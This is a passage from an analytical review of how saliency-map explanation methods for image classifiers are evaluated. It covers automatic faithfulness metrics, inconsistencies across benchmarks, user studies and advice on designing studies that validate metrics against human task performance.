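Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be somewhat unfaithful, since it has to leave something out. They therefore want researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. How faithful a method must be depends on its use, so deciding this takes evidence about users, even if measuring faithfulness doesn't.

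Chen and colleagues start from how an explanation will be used, and compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. In their tennis-racket example, a team narrows the goal of debugging a model to finding misleading correlations, and then to correlations between objects that usually appear together. Before testing any explanation method, the team should show that simpler tools aren't enough. For some decisions, the model's confidence is already hard to improve on as a guide.

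Each user study has a narrow scope. Grad-CAM's advantage on the husky task disappeared on the leaf task, so a result on one task doesn't reliably predict the result on another. Nobody can run a new study for every network, task and type of user. Automatic scores are easy to recompute for each network, but that only helps if they predict something the user cares about.

A compromise is to remove bad methods with automatic metrics and compare the rest in user studies. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* describes its own scores as a sanity check and argues that practitioners need a way to choose a method without too much work.

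A benchmark used to screen attribution methods has to keep the ones that help people. In Kares and colleagues' study, participants judged a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet most accurately with Grad-CAM. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues report in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* that Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score of 11 methods for the same type of network and the same dataset, so screening by deletion score would have eliminated it first.

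Pass-or-fail tests are better than rankings for screening attribution methods, because a failure is easier to interpret. But even a clear failure doesn't rule out every use. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomization test, yet people recognised facial expressions best from the pixels it selected.

### Auditors, developers and lay users

Suppose an auditor must decide whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on the rulers that doctors sometimes place next to moles. A convincing but wrong map could lead her to approve a faulty classifier, so she needs a faithful map. The best evidence comes from tests with known answers, such as those on hand-built networks, and it matters little whether the same maps help lay people identify birds. Researchers could still test auditors directly by training some classifiers to rely on rulers and others not to, then counting how many the auditors sort correctly.

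A developer looking for bugs can check what a map suggests. If it marks the tennis player instead of the racket, she can remove the player from the photograph and see whether the label changes. A false lead wastes some of her time, but even an imperfect map may be useful. Counting the planted bugs that developers find in an hour would therefore measure a map's value better than a deletion score. False reassurance is a bigger risk, because she may stop looking if a map wrongly marks the racket.

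Lay people deciding whether to accept a label usually can't run such checks. The relevant measure for them is how accurately they judge labels with the map, and none of the automatic metrics in the studies above reliably predicts this.

### Large benchmarks

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) scored 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs, retinal scans, aerial images and 3D data. Eleven of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness. On images, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first on one of these eleven and 11th or lower on the other ten. Occlusion ranked second on one metric and 16th on another.

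Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics' ranks for each method varied less than random ranks would. For four methods, including Occlusion and Gradient times Input, the test found this in only about 27 percent of cases, and it would find it in 10 percent even if the ranks were random.

Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, performed most consistently. But on images it ranked first on one faithfulness metric, insertion, and 11th on two others. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it, so it could not have ranked first in any of them.

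Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how much a method's ranks vary, along with the average. Reporting the variation reveals disagreement, but the average still weights every metric equally. Many of the faithfulness metrics work by changing pixels, so they can agree because they share a bias. They also tend to assume that each part of an image contributes independently to the output, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as a common assumption but don't endorse.

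The three complexity metrics in the benchmark agreed almost perfectly on images, but Klein and colleagues don't trust them. All three treat each pixel separately, so Grad-CAM's blobs score as more complex than scattered dots, although a blob looks simpler to a viewer. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new metrics or going back to user studies.

They found that rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or network to another, though Grad-CAM and its relatives were among the exceptions. Kowsar and colleagues found that rankings were much less stable. They used six metrics to score 11 methods on ImageNet and ten datasets of small medical images, with three types of network. The table shows Grad-CAM's rank among the 11 methods on four of the datasets, all with ResNet-50. The ranks come from the raw scores in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability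 Methods*.

| Images | Grad-CAM's rank by insertion | Grad-CAM's rank by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 11 |
| Blood cells | 11 | 11 |
| Organs on CT scans | 11 | 5 |
| Breast ultrasound | 11 | 1 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM is the best method by insertion and the worst by deletion, and on breast ultrasound the reverse is true. Seven of the 11 methods have deletion scores above 0.85 on ultrasound, so the network must have stayed confident in its label even when most of the image was gone. Deletion scores are not very informative about a map if the network would give almost the same answer for a blank image.

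The best method on ImageNet also depends on the metric. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores best on insertion, a variant of Integrated Gradients on deletion, SmoothGrad on infidelity, and Occlusion on sensitivity. Infidelity compares the change in output that a map implies with the actual change, and sensitivity measures robustness. The Spearman correlation between the insertion and deletion rankings is about −0.15.

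Kowsar and colleagues average each method's six ranks to find an overall winner, but their two published sets of averages differ. In the main results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM comes first with an average rank of 2.67. In the supplement, Grad-CAM averages 4.50 and Guided Backpropagation comes first with 3.83. Recalculating the ranks from the raw scores gives the supplement's figures, so the overall winner is Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization test.

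The average also seems to count one metric twice. Two of the six metrics gradually restore a blurred image, one measuring the network's confidence and the other whether it classifies the image correctly. Their scores are identical to three decimal places for every method on ImageNet, which suggests an error in the calculation or the table.

The results for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, show how much chance can affect a ranking. Guided Backpropagation only changes how gradients pass through ReLU units, and CLIP's image network has none, so the method should produce the same maps as the plain gradient. The two methods have identical insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet, but their infidelity scores, which depend on random changes to the image, are 0.139 and 0.143. Neighbouring methods in the infidelity ranking differ by at most 0.004, so chance could easily change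 their order.

Kowsar and colleagues use their results to recommend a method for each network and type of image, such as the plain gradient for CT scans with ResNet-50. They advise readers to check the recommendation on their own data first. That caution is justified because in the main results the plain gradient ties for first place on CT scans with an average rank of 4.83, and the next method has 5.39. They scored maps only for images the network classified correctly, so their results don't show which method would help someone notice a mistake.

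### Metrics for the question a user asks

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that insertion and deletion address only why the network chose a given class. A person looking at a saliency map of a husky may instead want to know why the network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", or why it classified the animal as a dog at all. The paper proposes four metrics for other questions: why one class rather than another, why one class rather than the rest of its group, why a group such as "dog", and why one group rather than another.

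For a comparison between two classes, they first produce a map of the evidence for class B over class A. They then black out the most salient 10 percent of the pixels, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. Their metric is

CCS = area under the curve of [probability of A − probability of B]

A higher score is better, because removing the evidence for B should leave the network leaning towards A.

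This addresses a weakness of ordinary maps. In *HIVE*, maps for the right class and the runner-up often highlighted the same object, which doesn't help people choose between the two classes. But Elisha and colleagues call their metrics user-aligned without reporting a user study, so they haven't validated the metrics against ratings or task performance.

Their results also give some reason for doubt. On ImageNet, for each of the four networks, all four metrics rank the five methods tested on that network in the same order. The best method may be the best for every question, or the metrics may mostly measure something the questions have in common, such as how quickly blacking out a map's top pixels disrupts the network.

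Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four researchers helped develop, wins every time except on CDROP. It came third on that older metric for comparisons between classes, and Elisha and colleagues treat this as evidence that CDROP is flawed. They may be right, but if the only reason to distrust CDROP is that the expected method lost, the result can't show which metric is better.

Colin and colleagues' fox task would be a good test of these metrics. Researchers could train one group of people with ordinary maps of kit foxes and another with maps showing why the network classified the image as "kit fox" rather than "red fox". They could then check whether the second group predicts the network's output better and whether the new metrics give higher scores to the maps that helped.

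### Scores trained on ratings, and simulated users

Another approach is to train a program to predict what people will think of an explanation. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) does this with the PASTA-score, which is trained on human judgements of explanations for four image datasets. Its benchmark covers 20 explanation methods, including some that use concepts instead of heatmaps.

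The PASTA-score is designed to replicate people's preferences, not their task performance. It could therefore replace asking people which maps they like, but preferences predicted performance poorly in the food and chest X-ray experiments. A program that always coloured the animal's head red might get a high PASTA-score. The paper suggests reporting the score alongside a faithfulness metric, which would help to detect such a program if the metric works.

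*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) proposes a metric, SenC, which compares how sensitive the prediction and the explanation are to the same features. A user study found that SenC agreed with human intuition. This is evidence about plausibility, but it doesn't show whether maps with better SenC scores help people with any task.

Simulated users come closer to measuring usefulness. In 2022, Valerie Chen and other researchers trained programs to do user-study tasks, such as predicting a model's output, with the same information that participants would see. If a program does better with one kind of explanation, that explanation contains more information relevant to the task. The researchers compared the programs' results with people's performance on the tasks, not with ratings. However, they worked mainly with tables of data instead of photographs.

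A simulated user can learn patterns that people would miss, so its success doesn't guarantee that people will succeed. For example, it could use the ranger's thousands of faint dots as easily as a bright red patch. Its failure is more informative, because people are unlikely to find information that a well-trained program can't. They might still do so if they have knowledge that the program lacks, such as that huskies often appear in snow.

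### Combining several metrics

A combination of metrics might predict what people think of an explanation even if no single metric does. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this for counterfactual explanations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* Unlike saliency maps, counterfactual explanations describe a change that would alter a model's answer, for instance that a mushroom would count as edible if it had a different smell.

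In the study, 167 people rated 85 such explanations for predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings on five qualities, including whether it was understandable and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics, such as how many features the explanation changed and how close the changed example was to real data.

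Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.31. The other correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1. Several metrics correlated more strongly within individual datasets, but the sign differed between datasets, with several correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 on mushrooms and between 0.37 and 0.52 on obesity.

The negative correlations on mushrooms may mean that people preferred more and larger changes, not fewer and smaller ones as Liedeker and colleagues conclude. Their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. Their conclusion holds only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, which they don't mention doing. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

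The researchers then tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in several kinds of statistical model and tested the models on explanations that weren't used to fit them. On average, the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean rating. Random forests did best, with a mean R² of −0.47, where 0 is as good as guessing the mean and 1 is perfect.

This counts against using these metrics as a substitute for ratings, but it doesn't rule out that some combination could work. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, very few for a model with up to seven predictors, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also measured ratings, not performance. The main implication for saliency maps is that reporting more metrics doesn't necessarily add information about users.

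### Claims that need no users

A paper with no user study can report that its method has a better deletion score than Grad-CAM for a particular network, set of images and fill value. It can also report that its maps change when the network's weights change, or that they mark the right pixels in a hand-built network. These facts about a method are useful and require no assumption about people.

The claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another needs support from tests with different biases, such as deletion and insertion, and from a test where the correct answer is known. Even then, the claim applies only to the networks and kinds of images tested.

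Automatic metrics alone are not enough evidence that a method makes a classifier easier to understand, helps doctors or increases justified trust. A paper can give these benefits as reasons for developing the method, but they are predictions that still need testing. A claim that a metric is "human-aligned" because it addresses a question people might ask also needs testing.

### Designing a validation study

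A study that tests whether a metric predicts usefulness should begin with a specific task and the people who would do it, such as radiologists deciding whether to accept a pneumonia label. "Understanding the model" is too vague. From the radiologists' task, researchers can work out what to measure and see that they need both right and wrong labels.

One group should work without maps and another with uninformative maps that look similar to the real ones. Where researchers know the correct map, a further group could see a deliberately displaced version of it. If people do no worse with the displaced map than with the correct one, the task is probably too insensitive to test a metric. A metric that doesn't score the displaced map below the correct one fails even without a comparison with people.

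Testing whether a metric predicts human performance across attribution methods requires more methods than any of the studies above used. A study needs about 14 methods to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.7 between the metric and human performance, and about 29 to detect a correlation of 0.5. Using 14 is realistic, since Klein and colleagues' benchmark applied that many to every type of network. At Colin and colleagues' estimate of $50 per method and task, testing 14 methods and two control groups on one task would cost about $800 with lay participants.

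People's results on the task must also differ reliably between methods. Colin and colleagues' leaf task had a reliability of only about 0.2, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to an observed correlation of about 0.31. Detecting a correlation that small would take nearly 80 methods. A pilot study can show whether people's results differ enough between methods to justify the full study, or whether each group needs more people.

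For comparisons between images, it is usually better to add images than to collect more answers for each one. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 215 images with two answers each, or 430 answers for each method. With 12 answers per image, about 107 images would be enough, but each method would need nearly 1,300 answers. The statistical model should treat both the images and the participants as samples.

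Researchers should choose the metrics before they see the human results, and report all of them. For deletion and insertion, they should test at least black, the average colour and blur as fill values. They should score the same maps that participants saw and subtract each image's random-order baseline from its score.

Researchers who rank attribution methods should report how certain each rank is. One way is to draw a new sample of images from the original set, with repeats allowed, rank the methods again, and do this a thousand times. They might then report that a method ranks between second and fifth instead of third. The same procedure works for human results if researchers resample participants as well as images.

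Resampling only the images in a large benchmark will make the ranks look too certain. Kowsar and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, so Grad-CAM's insertion score of 0.630 has a standard error of only about 0.003. Its rank hardly depends on which photographs they sampled, but it falls from first to last on images of blood cells. Researchers should therefore show the ranks separately for each network, dataset and fill value. If a metric predicts how well people perform on one task, researchers should test it on a second task before recommending it as a substitute for user studies.
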